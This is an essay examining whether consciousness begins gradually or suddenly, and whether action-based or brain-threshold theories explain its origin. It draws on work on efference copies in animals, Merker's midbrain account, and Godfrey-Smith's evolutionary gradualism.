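# Gradual and Sudden Accounts of How Consciousness Begins, and the Role of Acting in the World

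## What it means for consciousness to begin gradually or suddenly

Consciousness seems to have beginnings. On the usual scientific picture, no creature on the early Earth felt anything, a fertilised egg feels nothing, and a person in dreamless sleep feels nothing until they dream or wake. Theories disagree about how the change from no experience to some happens. Gradualism holds that consciousness begins through intermediate stages, with no single moment of onset. The rival view, sudden onset, holds that there is a sharp line between having no experience and having some.

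Theories also disagree about what gives rise to consciousness. Action-based theories attribute it to an animal's interaction with its surroundings, in which the animal's movements change what it senses next. Other theories attribute it to the internal organisation of the brain. Among these, brain-threshold theories hold that consciousness begins when some internal property of the brain, such as its integration or complexity, passes a critical point. This disagreement is separate from whether consciousness begins gradually or suddenly, since some action-based theories propose a sudden beginning and some brain-based theories propose a gradual one.

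### What counts as consciousness

Philosophers often define consciousness by pointing at examples. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, asks readers to look around, pinch the back of one hand, and consider whom they would revive from the dead if they could. The visual sensations, mild pain and thoughts share an obvious property, which is that there is "something it's like" to have them, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. On standard views, much else that goes on in the same head lacks this property, such as a fact that a person knows but is not thinking about, the processing that turns light on the retina into visible shapes, and the small corrections that keep a walker upright. The technical name for the property is phenomenal consciousness, and a plainer one is "experience".

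Being awake is different from being conscious. People have experiences while dreaming, and they often report dreams from non-REM sleep as well as from REM sleep, which is best known for long, story-like dreams. Waking up changes a great deal in the brain very quickly, but experience does not generally start then.

Self-awareness is also a separate matter, though some theorists have made it a requirement. The psychologist Velmans (2007), in *The Co-Evolution of Matter and Consciousness*, reviews proposals that consciousness arrived only with human language, or with a "theory of mind", the ability to think about one's own and other people's mental states. If so, a baby is a biological machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain, even when it cries. Velmans thinks any parent would find this absurd, but that is a weak argument by itself. A better one is that people can lose language or other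 capacities through brain damage and keep the rest of their experience. Verbal thoughts need language, but it doesn't follow that feeling a toothache does.

Skilled, intelligent behaviour is weaker evidence of experience than it looks. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the biologist T. H. Huxley retold the case of a patient of a Dr Mesnet who, while in an abnormal state, began writing a letter on the top sheet of a stack of ten. Someone pulled the sheet away after a line or two, and he carried on writing on the next one as if nothing had happened. After this had been repeated several times, the sheet in front of him held only his signature. He then acted as if he were rereading the letter, and wrote corrections on the blank paper where the faulty words would have been. Huxley thought it impossible to prove either that the man was conscious or that he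 was not.

### When the beginning might fall

The question of how consciousness begins arises on three timescales. The longest is the evolution of animals, where the question is which ancestors first had experiences, and whether there was a first at all. Another is the growth of an individual from embryo to fetus to infant. The shortest is the moment of perceiving or waking, as when someone sees a faint flash or comes round from an anaesthetic.

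An answer on one of these timescales does not settle the question for the others. If some brain mechanism switches on abruptly whenever an adult notices a flash, it may still have taken millions of years to evolve, and may take months to mature in each child. A sharp line also seems stranger in evolution than in one person's waking, because in evolution it could separate nearly identical species. Schwitzgebel points out that it could fall between two species of toad, one with just barely what consciousness requires and the other slightly short of it.

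A change can be fast and still pass through intermediate states. Water cools for a long time without altering much and then freezes, but it passes through partly frozen states as it does. Similarly, an experiment showing that the brain changes quickly supports a rapid onset of consciousness, but leaves open whether there was a brief period in which experience was neither clearly present nor clearly absent.

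### What "by degrees" can mean

Someone who says that consciousness comes by degrees may be making any of three claims.

The most familiar is that experience can be richer or poorer. Schwitzgebel compares it with money. A sea anemone might have about $1.50 worth of consciousness, a wee flicker of feeling when something noxious touches it, while a human being with detailed sight, hearing and touch all at once is a millionaire. Yet having a single cent is still discretely different from having none. Evolution could have enriched experience as slowly as anyone likes and there would still have been a first cent. So the discovery that one animal's experience is richer than another's, or that an infant's grows richer by the month, is no evidence against a sharp beginning. (Schwitzgebel himself rejects the sharp beginning, on other grounds.)

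A more radical claim is that experience has borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that any experience is present. Turquoise is a borderline case of green in this sense, and there need be no exact shade at which green stops. Borderline experience is easy to confuse with indistinct experience. A person can picture a speckled hen without picturing a particular number of speckles, and a person who has just woken may be unable to tell dream from bedroom, but both are definitely having experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether borderline cases are possible, since nobody can imagine what one would be like.

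The remaining claim is that evolution may have assembled experience gradually, over a long period, from components that are not experience on their own. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, compares this to life. Biologists now understand life as a cluster of capacities, some to do with metabolism and some with reproduction, though an earlier biologist might have argued that it is simply present or absent. Viruses have only some of these capacities. If experience is like that, its history is partly a history of other things, such as sensing, coordinated action and having a point of view, which came together late. It would also be pointless to score how conscious a creature is. Godfrey-Smith explicitly rejects the idea that a creature's features add up to 0.6 or 0.2 of sentience, or even that creatures form a single line from less conscious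 to more.

Gradual assembly makes borderline cases likely but does not guarantee them. An example that the psychologist and philosopher James (1890) used in a different argument in *The Principles of Psychology* shows why. If a pound weight moves a balance, a single ounce may not move it at all. Each ounce contributes, but the balance starts to move only when the full pound is there. The components of experience could likewise have accumulated one at a time over millions of years, with experience starting only when the last was in place. A gradualist who appeals to gradual assembly needs a further reason to deny that there was a last step of this kind.

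### Two independent questions

Crossing the two disagreements gives four positions. The entries below are examples, and the prose after the table says where they fit badly.

| | Engagement with the world does the work | Internal brain organisation does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Godfrey-Smith: experience grew out of the way animals sense and act | Daniel Dennett's "fame in the brain": a state is conscious if enough of the brain's other processes can use it |
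| Sudden | Nicholas Humphrey: animals monitored their own responses to stimulation, and felt qualities later arose "out of the blue" | Global workspace theory, read as a threshold: information becomes conscious when it spreads abruptly across the brain |

Dennett's view is gradualist even though it is entirely about the inside of the head. It ties consciousness to a state's fame in the brain, which comes in degrees because the state's outputs may reach working memory but not speech, or reach both for only a moment. Schwitzgebel sees no theoretical reason to pick an exact amount of fame at which consciousness starts.

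The global workspace is a brain-wide network that makes selected information available to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. Defenders of the theory describe a rapid, self-sustaining spread of activity, which they call ignition, so the theory is a sudden account only on the timescale of a single perception. Across species, information sharing seems to be a matter of degree. Even jellyfish and snails coordinate whole-body movements by nerve signals, and Schwitzgebel asks whether that is "workspace" enough.

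The psychologist Humphrey fits this classification least well. In his theory, as summarised in Closer to Truth's *Humphrey's Mental Representations and Brain Attractors*, early animals responded to stimulation and then began to monitor their responses through an efference copy, an internal copy of the motor command. This gave them a simple representation of what the stimulation was about. Later the activity became private, running in feedback loops within the nervous system. It lasted longer and settled into attractor states, patterns towards which a system tends to return. These states gave rise to the seemingly inexplicable qualities of sensation. The theory starts from bodily responses, but the abrupt step happens in circuits inside the animal, so Humphrey could reasonably be placed one column to the right.

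A purer example of that position would be the view that consciousness began suddenly with the ability to learn or to respond adaptively, which Velmans lists without endorsing. But even the Mimosa plant shows a simple form of learning. Its leaflets close when touched, stop closing if the same touch continues, and close again when an experimenter switches from water drops to brush strokes. Anyone who uses learning to draw a sharp line therefore has to say which kind of learning is required, and how much of it.

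Integrated information theory is hard to place for a different reason. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, Φ, a measure of how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts taken separately. The theory clearly belongs in the right-hand column because it doesn't require sensing or acting, but its row depends on what "by degrees" means. Φ can rise smoothly, so experience can be greater or smaller by any amount. But the neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, takes any value above zero to imply a tiny amount of experience, and the difference between zero and more than zero is sharp.

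Consciousness may have evolved gradually even if it appeared late. Godfrey-Smith allows that experience might depend on working memory, a global workspace or some feature of the cerebral cortex, so that only vertebrates or only mammals have it. These features might still have developed slowly, as most complex traits do. Gradualism can therefore be "historically shallow or historically deep". It also does not require attributing a slight degree of feeling to bacteria. Godfrey-Smith notes that height comes in degrees too, and recognizing this does not increase the number of people who count as tall.

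### Huxley, James and Lloyd Morgan

The dispute took something like its present shape in the decades after Darwin. Descartes had held that animals are machines without feeling. In an 1874 address, Huxley conceded that nobody could refute this, but he declined to believe it. He thought the "doctrine of continuity" was too well established for him to suppose that a complex natural phenomenon appears suddenly, with no simpler versions before it. He applied this reasoning to individual development, waking and evolution. Consciousness, he said, grows "from a dim glimmer to its full light" in the infant and in the adult waking from sleep or a faint. He argued that the lower animals probably have a less intense consciousness that foreshadows ours, because they have a less developed form of the part of the brain that serves consciousness in humans.

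The argument works well against the idea that consciousness first appeared, fully formed, in human beings, but it is much weaker against sudden onset in general. A glimmer that brightens is poorer experience becoming richer, and the glimmer itself may have started suddenly. Huxley was not an action-based theorist either. He put the source of consciousness in the brain and thought it had no influence on an animal's body, comparing it to the steam whistle on a locomotive.

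James argued that such reasoning leaves a gap. According to the philosophers of evolution, evolution only rearranges materials that were there from the start, so brains are atoms of the original nebula in new positions. Feeling, however, does not look like another arrangement of atoms. With the first feeling, "an entirely new nature seems to slip in", and this is a break even if the feeling is small or "nascent". James compared the appeal to smallness to the excuse of a girl in the novel *Midshipman Easy*, who defended having an illegitimate baby by saying it was a very small one. For evolution to be smooth, consciousness must therefore have been present "at the very origin of things", with a speck of mind attached to every atom.

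James himself rejected this "mind-dust" because he thought specks of feeling could never add up to a larger feeling. If twelve men are each given one word of a sentence, he argued, there is no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere, however close together they stand. This left him with a discontinuity, which he admitted many readers would find intolerable. More than a century later, Velmans prefers the option James rejected. On this "continuity theory", consciousness has accompanied matter from the beginning and has developed along with it, whereas gradualism says that consciousness arrived by stages.

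James's whole argument depends on treating feeling as a single new nature, which Godfrey-Smith denies. He argues that the phrase "something it's like" is a way of saying that some beings experience their lives, and that the "something" isn't a thing that has to be brought into existence. The ability to experience one's life may be graded. He also uses the demand for continuity against the other side, since a sudden switch in experience combined with smooth change in the biology looks like dualism, the doctrine that mind is something over and above matter. A believer in sudden onset can avoid this charge only if the biology also changes abruptly.

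The zoologist and psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan tried to keep both continuity and novelty. In *Emergence*, later the first lecture of his 1923 book *Emergent Evolution*, Morgan (1921) distinguished "resultants" from "emergents". When carbon combines with sulphur, the compound's weight is a resultant, because it is the sum of the two weights and a chemist could work it out beforehand. Some of the compound's other properties are emergents, because they are unlike those of either ingredient and, Morgan held, nobody could have predicted them before seeing a case. He counted the advent of mind among the emergents. He granted that an emergent step may look like a leap, but thought it "best regarded as a qualitative change of direction, or critical turning-point", with the underlying quantities still changing smoothly.

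This does not settle whether the change is gradual or sudden, since a road can change direction at a corner or round a long bend, and Morgan did not say which he meant. He also offered no mechanism. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Alexander, he held that science must accept emergents "with natural piety", as facts about how the world is put together. Critics have objected to this ever since. A brain-threshold theory can improve on Morgan's account only if it names the property that reaches its critical point and gives some reason why experience should begin there.

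## How moving animals tell their own effects from events in the world

Action-based theories also have to explain what about moving and sensing could contribute to experience. Many start from a problem that only moving animals have. If an animal never moved, a shadow sweeping across its eye would mean that something outside had moved, but for a swimming animal, the same sweep may mean only that the animal has turned. The receptors respond the same way in both cases, so the animal needs some other means of telling them apart.

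Reflexes make the problem worse. When the whole scene slides past, many animals turn to follow it, which keeps them on course when a gust or a current swings them round. But the scene also slides past when an animal chooses to turn. If it turns right, everything appears to move left, and the reflex should turn it back left.

### Predicting and subtracting

In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, the physiologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) proposed that the nervous system uses a prediction to tell an animal's own effects from events in the world. In a passage translated by Hoffmann (2018), they asked what the nervous system does with the sensory signals that its own commands cause, whereas their contemporaries mostly traced the path from a stimulus to a response. They called the signals caused by these commands reafference. Sensory change that the world causes is exafference.

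In their model, a motor centre sends a command to the muscles and a copy of that command, called an efference copy, to the part of the brain that handles incoming signals. The muscles move the animal, which changes what its receptors pick up. The brain uses the copy to predict this change, subtracts the prediction from the actual input, and treats the residual as information about the world.

For turning left and right the arithmetic is short. With speeds in degrees per second, and rightward counted as positive:

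sensed motion = world motion − own motion

residual = sensed motion − predicted motion

Suppose a predator turns right at a speed of 10 while its prey moves right at 3. The predator's eye registers the prey's motion as 3 − 10 = −7, a leftward drift, even though the prey is moving right. The efference copy gives a predicted drift of −10, the drift a motionless object would produce. Subtracting the prediction leaves −7 − (−10) = 3, the prey's true speed.

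If the eye is turned upside down in its socket, left and right change places. When the animal then turns right at 10 degrees per second in a still world, the eye registers +10 instead of −10. The prediction is still −10, so the residual is 20. The reflex responds as it would to a scene moving rightwards at 20 degrees per second, and turns the animal further right. This faster turn raises the residual again, so the animal ends up circling.

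### Flies and fish with reversed vision

*On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979) describes an experiment in which von Holst and Mittelstaedt let a drone fly, *Eristalis*, walk inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned with it. When the cylinder stood still, the fly turned freely, although its own turns swept the stripes across its eyes much as the moving cylinder had. When von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees, it spun round and round. This suggests that the fly still sees the stripes during its own turns, since a fly that was blind while turning would have no reason to spin.

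In the same year the neurobiologist Roger Sperry reported similar circling in fish after he surgically rotated an eye by 180 degrees. The circling continued after he removed the balance organs in the inner ear, but it stopped when he removed the optic lobe that received the rotated eye's signals. Sperry concluded that the command to move also sends a signal into the visual centres to compensate for the shift of the image. He called this signal a corollary discharge.

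Neither experiment proves that there is a copy. Heisenberg and Wolf note that Mittelstaedt himself pointed this out for the fly in 1951. Without a copy, the animal with the inverted eye has a residual of 10 rather than 20, which still sends it round in circles. A fly with normal vision doesn't need a copy either, because its command to turn could overpower the reflex. Suppose the reflex pushes back with a strength equal to the speed of the turn, and the fly issues a command worth 20 degrees per second. The fly will settle at 10 degrees per second, where the command minus the push equals its speed, so the reflex halves the turn but doesn't prevent it. The same reasoning applies to Sperry's fish.

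Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a meter that measured how hard it tried to turn, and used a motor to move the scene around it. The flies made abrupt turning efforts that lasted about half a second. During these efforts, a fly did not respond if the scene moved as it would have during a real turn, but responded quickly and vigorously if the scene moved in the opposite direction. A command that merely overpowered the reflex would have left the fly responsive to movement in both directions. Heisenberg and Wolf therefore attributed the result to an efference copy specific to the direction of the turn. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, cite later work that found such a signal in the visual cells of flies.

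### Crickets, gliding fish and a worm

Sperry's term, "corollary discharge", has become broader than "efference copy". *A History of Corollary Discharge* uses it for any motor-related timing signal that influences sensorimotor processing, and uses "efference copy" only for a signal that subtracts predictable input.

The wiring for telling self-caused effects from outside events can be very simple. A singing cricket risks deafening itself, so it inhibits its auditory neurons while it sings. Poulet and Hedwig, in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced this inhibition to a single neuron.

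Other animals need more than a copy of the motor command. Fish sense the flow of water with the lateral line, a row of receptors along the body. When a fish stops beating its tail, it keeps gliding, and water keeps streaming over the receptors although the muscles are idle. Jékely and colleagues point out that the corollary discharge can persist through the glide. The fish's nervous system has to allow for both the command and what the movement will do, given the body's inertia. The corollary discharge can also occur without real movement. In a tethered fish whose motor neurons are producing the rhythm of swimming, the lateral line's neurons fire less, in step with the motor activity.

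The flow a fish causes by moving also carries information about how its body is bending, which would be lost if all of that flow were cancelled. Skandalis, Lunsford and Liao (2021) propose in *Corollary discharge enables proprioception from lateral line sensory feedback* that the discharge reshapes this input into a usable sense of posture and movement.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and several of them combine sensory and motor signals. Jékely and colleagues describe how the RIA interneurons use calcium signals in separate compartments of each cell to register the commands that swing the worm's head. According to *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans*, one interneuron combines posture, sensation and movement, so that the worm can detect how a stimulus varies across space and steer accordingly. In *Corollary discharge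 promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit*, Ji, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2021) imaged the interneuron AIY, which carries information about both temperature and the worm's current movement. Feedback from the motor circuit to AIY helps sustain that movement as the worm navigates by temperature.

The clearest case of the worm discounting its own effects involves carbon dioxide. The worm gives off the gas and may enter its own plume when it crawls backwards. During reversals, the motor circuit releases a chemical signal that quiets the neurons that sense carbon dioxide, and worms with this pathway broken overreact to the gas. The mechanism works more like a switch than like the subtraction in the worked example, because the circuit releases the signal during reversals whether or not there is a plume behind the worm.

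### An early form of self

Jékely and colleagues treat reafference as a resource as well as a nuisance. Other research on efference copies tends to treat it as a nuisance that the brain has to remove. The bacterium *E. coli* detects whether a chemical is getting stronger by sampling as it swims, and an animal that stayed still would miss much of the information it would get by moving.

They distinguish two kinds of reafference. Translocational reafference comes from moving or rotating relative to something outside the body, such as water, light or gravity. When a jellyfish tilts as it swims, small weights shift inside its statocysts, the gravity sensors around the edge of its bell. Deformational reafference comes from changing the body's own shape, as when a muscle contracts and nearby receptors detect the stretch. Exploring a surface with a finger produces both kinds.

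An animal can use either variety without a corollary discharge. Sponges have no neurons, but they pump water through their bodies to feed, and cells near the outlet probably detect when a blockage weakens the flow. The sponge then contracts and expels the waste. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* has some flow sensors at the very tip of its head, where the water stays still as it swims. Because of the shape of its body, its own movement barely affects these sensors, so it can respond more efficiently to currents from elsewhere without the kind of filtering neuron that a cricket needs.

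Jékely and colleagues say that an organism has a "body-self" when reafference ties its acting and sensing together so that it can do both as a single unit. The body-self includes the sensors, the muscles, the layout of the body and, if there is one, the brain. Organisms can have a body-self to different degrees. A sponge has part of one, and an actively swimming jellyfish has a more integrated one than a polyp that spends its life attached to a rock.

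On this account, corollary discharge evolved later. Biologists have so far found it only in bilaterians, the group of animals with left and right sides that includes worms, insects and vertebrates. Jellyfish may not need it, since an animal that repeats the same swimming motion can handle the effects without a signal indicating which action is under way. Or they may have it in circuits that nobody has examined closely enough. Jékely and colleagues argue that where corollary discharge exists, the nervous system actively marks the distinction between self and other, and the animal "embodies a self in a richer sense".

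This is a good case that the self was assembled gradually, since each step is useful on its own and living animals illustrate many of the stages, but it is much weaker evidence that experience arose gradually. Jékely and colleagues use "self" to mean a unit that acts and senses, which they present as more basic than the conscious human self. It would take a separate argument to show that having more of this self brings an animal closer to feeling something. Godfrey-Smith gives one in his wider account of how experience grew out of animal action, and the neuroscientist Björn Merker had earlier given a different one.

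### A stable world in the midbrain

In his 2005 paper *The liabilities of mobility*, Merker started from what people do and don't experience when they move. Someone who turns to look out of a window sees the room stay still. They are unaware of the image sliding across the retina, the corrections that cancel the slide, and the many separate muscle contractions involved in the turn. Merker inferred that consciousness evolved to help mobile animals decide what to do. Deciding is easier when the brain has already removed the effects of the body's own movement and can relate needs and possible targets to a stable world.

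Two years later, in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker placed the core of this system in the upper brainstem. The roof of the midbrain contains the superior colliculus, where maps of what the animal sees, hears and touches line up with one another and with signals for turning the eyes and head. Nearby structures handle motivation and the choice of actions. He argued that these structures together support a basic form of experience, which the cortex enriches. He pointed to rats that still behave in organised ways after losing their cortex, and to children born with almost none who smile, laugh and respond to familiar people.

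Critics reply that such behaviour may occur without experience. People with damage to the primary visual cortex can sometimes point accurately at objects they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. Their pathway from the eye to the superior colliculus is usually intact, so if that pathway were enough for visual experience, they should see something. Merker responds that cortical damage also disrupts the midbrain. A cat that ignores everything on one side after losing visual cortex can start responding to that side again after a further injury to the opposite superior colliculus. This shows that an intact midbrain can fail to work normally, but the cat's recovered response doesn't establish that it sees anything. The midbrain may also be necessary for consciousness only because it enables other parts of the brain to produce it.

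The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein extended Merker's idea to insects in 2016, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*. They held that the vertebrate midbrain supports experience because it builds a unified model of the moving animal in its surroundings, from the animal's own perspective. Insects have no midbrain of this kind, but Barron and Klein argued that other structures in their brains build such a model. An important one is the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain that tracks which way the insect is facing and helps control its movement. They concluded that insects have experience too, and that it goes back to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago.

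Barron and Klein did not extend the conclusion to *C. elegans*. A hungry worm moves about more and disperses, whereas a hungry ant or bee can head for a place where it found food before. They took this to mean that the worm lacks a unified model of itself in space. The worm does some correcting for its own movements, so in their view such correction is not enough for experience, which also depends on how the corrected signals are combined.

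Barron and Klein's argument is open to every doubt about Merker's. If the human midbrain doesn't produce experience, finding its equivalent in a bee is no evidence that the bee has any. Their appeal to function might also attribute experience to more things than they want. Some robot vacuum cleaners build a map of a room while tracking their own position and heading in it, and few people believe that these machines have experiences. Barron and Klein could require a richer model, but then they would have to say what else it needs and show that insects have it.

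In *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2017) discusses a worry raised by the biologist Shelley Adamo. Insects are under intense selection to keep their brains small, so they may have only as much machinery for reward as they need. An insect could then be an excellent navigator even though things hardly go well or badly for it. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is possible for some insects and spiders. Bees are a poor example because they are very sensitive to rewards and harmful events, as Barron has emphasised.

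### Does tracking oneself produce experience?

Other theorists give the efference copy a more direct role. Humphrey, whose theory begins with animals monitoring their own responses, suggested that corollary discharge may be critical to creating phenomenal consciousness. *Sharing the World* describes this as a way to separate what is happening in the world from what is happening to oneself. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* says the mechanism needs at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and an interneuron between them, so that the sensory signal can occur with or without the copy. Simpler forms of reafference, such as a bacterium's, would involve no feeling.

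This proposal is at least definite, but it requires so little that the singing cricket would qualify with its one inhibitory neuron. It is also hard to see why adding a copy should make a signal felt, when the copy so often reduces the feeling. People can hardly tickle themselves, and the usual explanation is that the brain discounts the touch of their own hands.

Simple machines can do the subtraction too. A speakerphone predicts how the sound from its loudspeaker will return through its microphone, and subtracts the prediction so callers don't hear their own echo. This separates reafference from exafference almost exactly as von Holst and Mittelstaedt described. In *The Sensation Modulating Network*, Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) report a similar separation in simulated bodies. Their measure of the link between action and input, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.998 for self-caused input and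 about 0.05 for input decoupled from the body's actions. They don't claim that this produces experience. They consider the ability to halt an action and hold still the most important feature, but claim only that it gives directed attention a place in the architecture.

People's eyes jump several times a second, and each jump sweeps the whole scene across the retina, yet people don't see this motion. The suppression of this motion may not depend entirely on a motor command. *Visuo-motor updating in individuals with heightened autistic traits* describes experiments on retinas removed from mice and pigs. When the image in front of such a retina shifted as it would during an eye movement, the retina's cells responded less to a flash that followed. This reduced response lasted much longer than the suppression people show in behavioural tests, so an efference copy may still be necessary to end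 it on time.

This evidence counts against theories that treat the subtraction itself as an experience, but not against Merker's, because he expected the corrections to be unconscious and only the stable world they produce to be experienced. He still has to explain why that result is felt when a robot's corrected map presumably isn't.

Godfrey-Smith also warns against inferring too much from unconscious processing in humans. Experiments show that a person can do each of several things unconsciously while conscious of something else, but it doesn't follow that anyone could do them all at once while conscious of nothing. The fact that awake adults don't notice eye-movement corrections therefore doesn't show that an animal could perceive, choose and act with no experience at all.

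His own view is that registering one's own actions is one component of experience, alongside complex sensing, the integration of the senses, and the evaluation of events as good or bad. He says he isn't sure how these fit together or which matter most. The speakerphone isn't a counterexample to this view, since it has only the first component. But the view also makes the efference copy much less informative about where experience begins, so finding one in a worm, or failing to find one in a jellyfish, is only weak evidence about whether the animal feels anything.

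## Godfrey-Smith's account of how experience grew out of animal action

Godfrey-Smith has the most explicit account of how those components could have come together. He thinks experience evolved gradually, and he traces it to the way animals act. He developed this account over three popular books, *Other Minds*, *Metazoa* and *Living on Earth*, but he argues for it most carefully in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*.

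Godfrey-Smith's argument starts from the general point that complex traits evolve gradually rather than appearing whole. Eyes are a good example, because living animals still have many of the intermediate forms. The zoologist Dan-Eric Nilsson sorts eyes into four classes, the highest of which has high-resolution vision, but Godfrey-Smith points out that some animals fall between the classes. Scallops, for example, are on the border between seeing a blurred image and only sensing the direction of light. If materialism is true, so that experience is part of an animal's biology rather than something added to it, experience probably arose gradually too.

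Godfrey-Smith allows one exception, an abrupt change in the biology itself. James's balance illustrates this kind of change, because its tipping is a sudden physical event. Anyone who believes consciousness began with a last step therefore needs to find a similarly sudden change in the history of nervous systems, and brain-threshold theories offer candidates.

Without such a change, a sharp line would have to separate a parent from its almost identical offspring. The philosopher Birch (2021), reviewing *Metazoa* in *The hatching of consciousness*, finds such a line arbitrary. He thinks a materialist probably has to accept gradualism, though he can't make sense of a creature that neither definitely feels nor definitely doesn't.

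In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) uses "weak gradualism" for the view that experience begins at a sharp line and grows richer beyond it, and "strong gradualism" for the view that there is no such line. He thinks a gradual history makes strong gradualism likely but does not prove it.

### The inattentive driver

To explain how experience evolved, Godfrey-Smith first has to describe it in the animals we know best, humans. He uses the philosopher David Armstrong's case of a driver on a long, dull road who thinks about other things for miles, then "comes to" and realises how far they have gone. Armstrong thought the driver had been perceiving the road all along and had lacked only introspective consciousness, an awareness of their own mental states. Some recent writers hold that the driver was conscious of the daydream and not of the road. If they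 are right, people can do something as demanding as driving without experiencing what they are responding to.

Godfrey-Smith thinks this makes experience too narrow. He says the driver has an "experiential profile", the total way things feel to someone at a moment. Tomorrow's plans may be at the centre of it, but the road, the hard seat, the temperature, the driver's mood and the hours since lunch all contribute. A softer seat or a full stomach would change how it feels to be that driver, even if their attention never left the plans.

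A defender of the narrow view can accept that last point. Tiredness might change how the daydream feels even though the driver doesn't feel tired. Or attention might switch between the road and the daydream too fast for the driver to notice. Godfrey-Smith offers the case of someone who is attending to the road while a song runs through their head and sets a rhythm for the drive. Describing this as attention alternating between the road and the song seems forced, but he admits he couldn't rule it out by introspection. He presents the profile as a fallible report of what he observes, and wonders whether other people's attention is narrower than his.

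A profile has breadth, because many things contribute to it at once, and focus, because attention picks out one or two of them. Godfrey-Smith guesses that breadth evolved first. An animal that senses and acts as a single unit has to combine what it sees, what touches it and the state of its body. The focus of human experience depends a good deal on working memory, verbal report and the ability to think about one's own thoughts, and at least some of these came late. On this account, the late features changed a kind of experience that already existed.

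The evidence doesn't require this order. Many animals are less unified than people. In some, the two sides of the brain work fairly separately, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Breadth may also have come late, and Godfrey-Smith says he is pursuing one possibility without having ruled out the other.

### From single cells to Cambrian animals

The evolutionary story begins long before animals. Every known cell senses its surroundings and responds to them, and some cells may keep a trace of what happened a moment ago. Godfrey-Smith and others call this minimal cognition. Unlike the warming of a stone in the sun, these responses help the cell stay alive. The cell has a very thin point of view, because it registers conditions and some are better for it than others. This is not enough for feeling, and in 2023 Godfrey-Smith said flatly that plants and bacteria "are out". Even so,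 he lectured the following year on the relation between minimal cognition and minimal sentience, according to Stanford University's *Kant Lecture Series with Dr. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Lecture 2* (2024).

An animal made of many cells can't move as a whole unless the cells work together. Godfrey-Smith assumes that early nervous systems mainly solved this problem, in animals built roughly like today's polyps and jellyfish. *Hydra*, a tiny freshwater polyp with at most a few thousand neurons, gives some idea of what those nervous systems could do. In 2017 the neuroscientists Christophe Dupre and Rafael Yuste reported that it has several non-overlapping nets of neurons, four by Godfrey-Smith's count. Each net spreads through the body and has its own function. The neurons also produce rhythms of their own, which the animal's simple senses adjust. Such an animal can act with its whole body, but because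 its tasks are divided between nets, it hardly has a single point of view.

Jellyfish that swim actively come next. They have better senses than polyps, and more of the body takes part in a single action. Godfrey-Smith is tentative about this stage because, when he wrote, nobody had analysed the neural activity of jellyfish in as much detail as that of *Hydra*.

The next stage is the bilaterian body, with its left and right sides. Bilaterians register their own movements and take them into account when interpreting what they sense, which adds a distinction between self and other to the point of view. Activity across a bilaterian's whole brain also changes with what the animal is doing, as the neuroscientists Harris Kaplan and Manuel Zimmer described in a 2020 review. This happens in areas that researchers usually call sensory as well as in motor areas, and events inside or outside the animal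 can alter the pattern at many points. Godfrey-Smith concludes that whatever the animal senses reaches a brain already engaged in action.

Kaplan and Zimmer proposed these patterns as a possible universal principle of neural activity, though researchers had found them only in bilaterians. The patterns look similar in invertebrates and vertebrates whose last common ancestor lived before the Cambrian. If both groups inherited them from that ancestor, the patterns are more than 540 million years old, but they may have evolved more than once. It is also unclear whether they direct an animal's actions, track them, or both.

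During the Cambrian, animals hunted one another on a new scale, and good senses and fast movement became much more valuable. An animal with eyes can respond to an object it isn't touching and follow it as it moves, so its point of view takes in distant objects as well as conditions at its skin. In Godfrey-Smith's account, this richer kind of agent evolved from the older machinery for coordinating movement. He calls the whole process "experientialization", and in his view experience doesn't begin at any single stage of it.

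The reconstruction is weakest near the start. No living animal has a partly formed nervous system, and *Hydra* is a modern animal with as long an evolutionary history as humans. Godfrey-Smith admits that he might be wrong to emphasize coordinating action. If the first nervous systems mainly processed what animals sensed, the case for tracing experience to action would be weaker.

### Why any of this should feel like something

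A sceptic can accept every stage of this account and still ask why the result should feel like anything. Godfrey-Smith answers by comparing brain-wide activity with experiential profiles. If a nervous system works through large patterns of activity, anything that disturbs the pattern affects the state of the whole system. What an animal sees, the ground under it and its hunger would all affect that state, much as the road, the seat and a missed lunch all affect how a driver feels.

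In 2023 Godfrey-Smith named this the "neural dynamics of subjectivity". Nervous systems combine point-to-point signals between neurons with rhythms that spread over large areas, such as the brain waves that an EEG records. He conjectures that this combination is pivotal to felt experience. Much of his evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory, which studies fruit flies. In an experiment that Martyna Grabowska and colleagues published in 2020, flies saw a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Each fly's brain activity reflected the flicker of the object it was attending to, usually the large one. The experimenters then activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to associate the small object with reward. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and its flicker became synchronized with one of the brain's own faster rhythms, at 20 to 30 cycles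 a second. Earlier work had found that this rhythm responded much less to objects when flies were in a sleep-like state.

A fly has about 200,000 neurons and no cortex, so these experiments are good evidence that these rhythms are involved in attention in brains very unlike ours. They are weaker evidence about feeling. They also complicate the claim that focus came late, since a fly that selects one object over another already has a kind of focus. Godfrey-Smith could reply that attention evolved separately in insects, or that only report and working memory came late.

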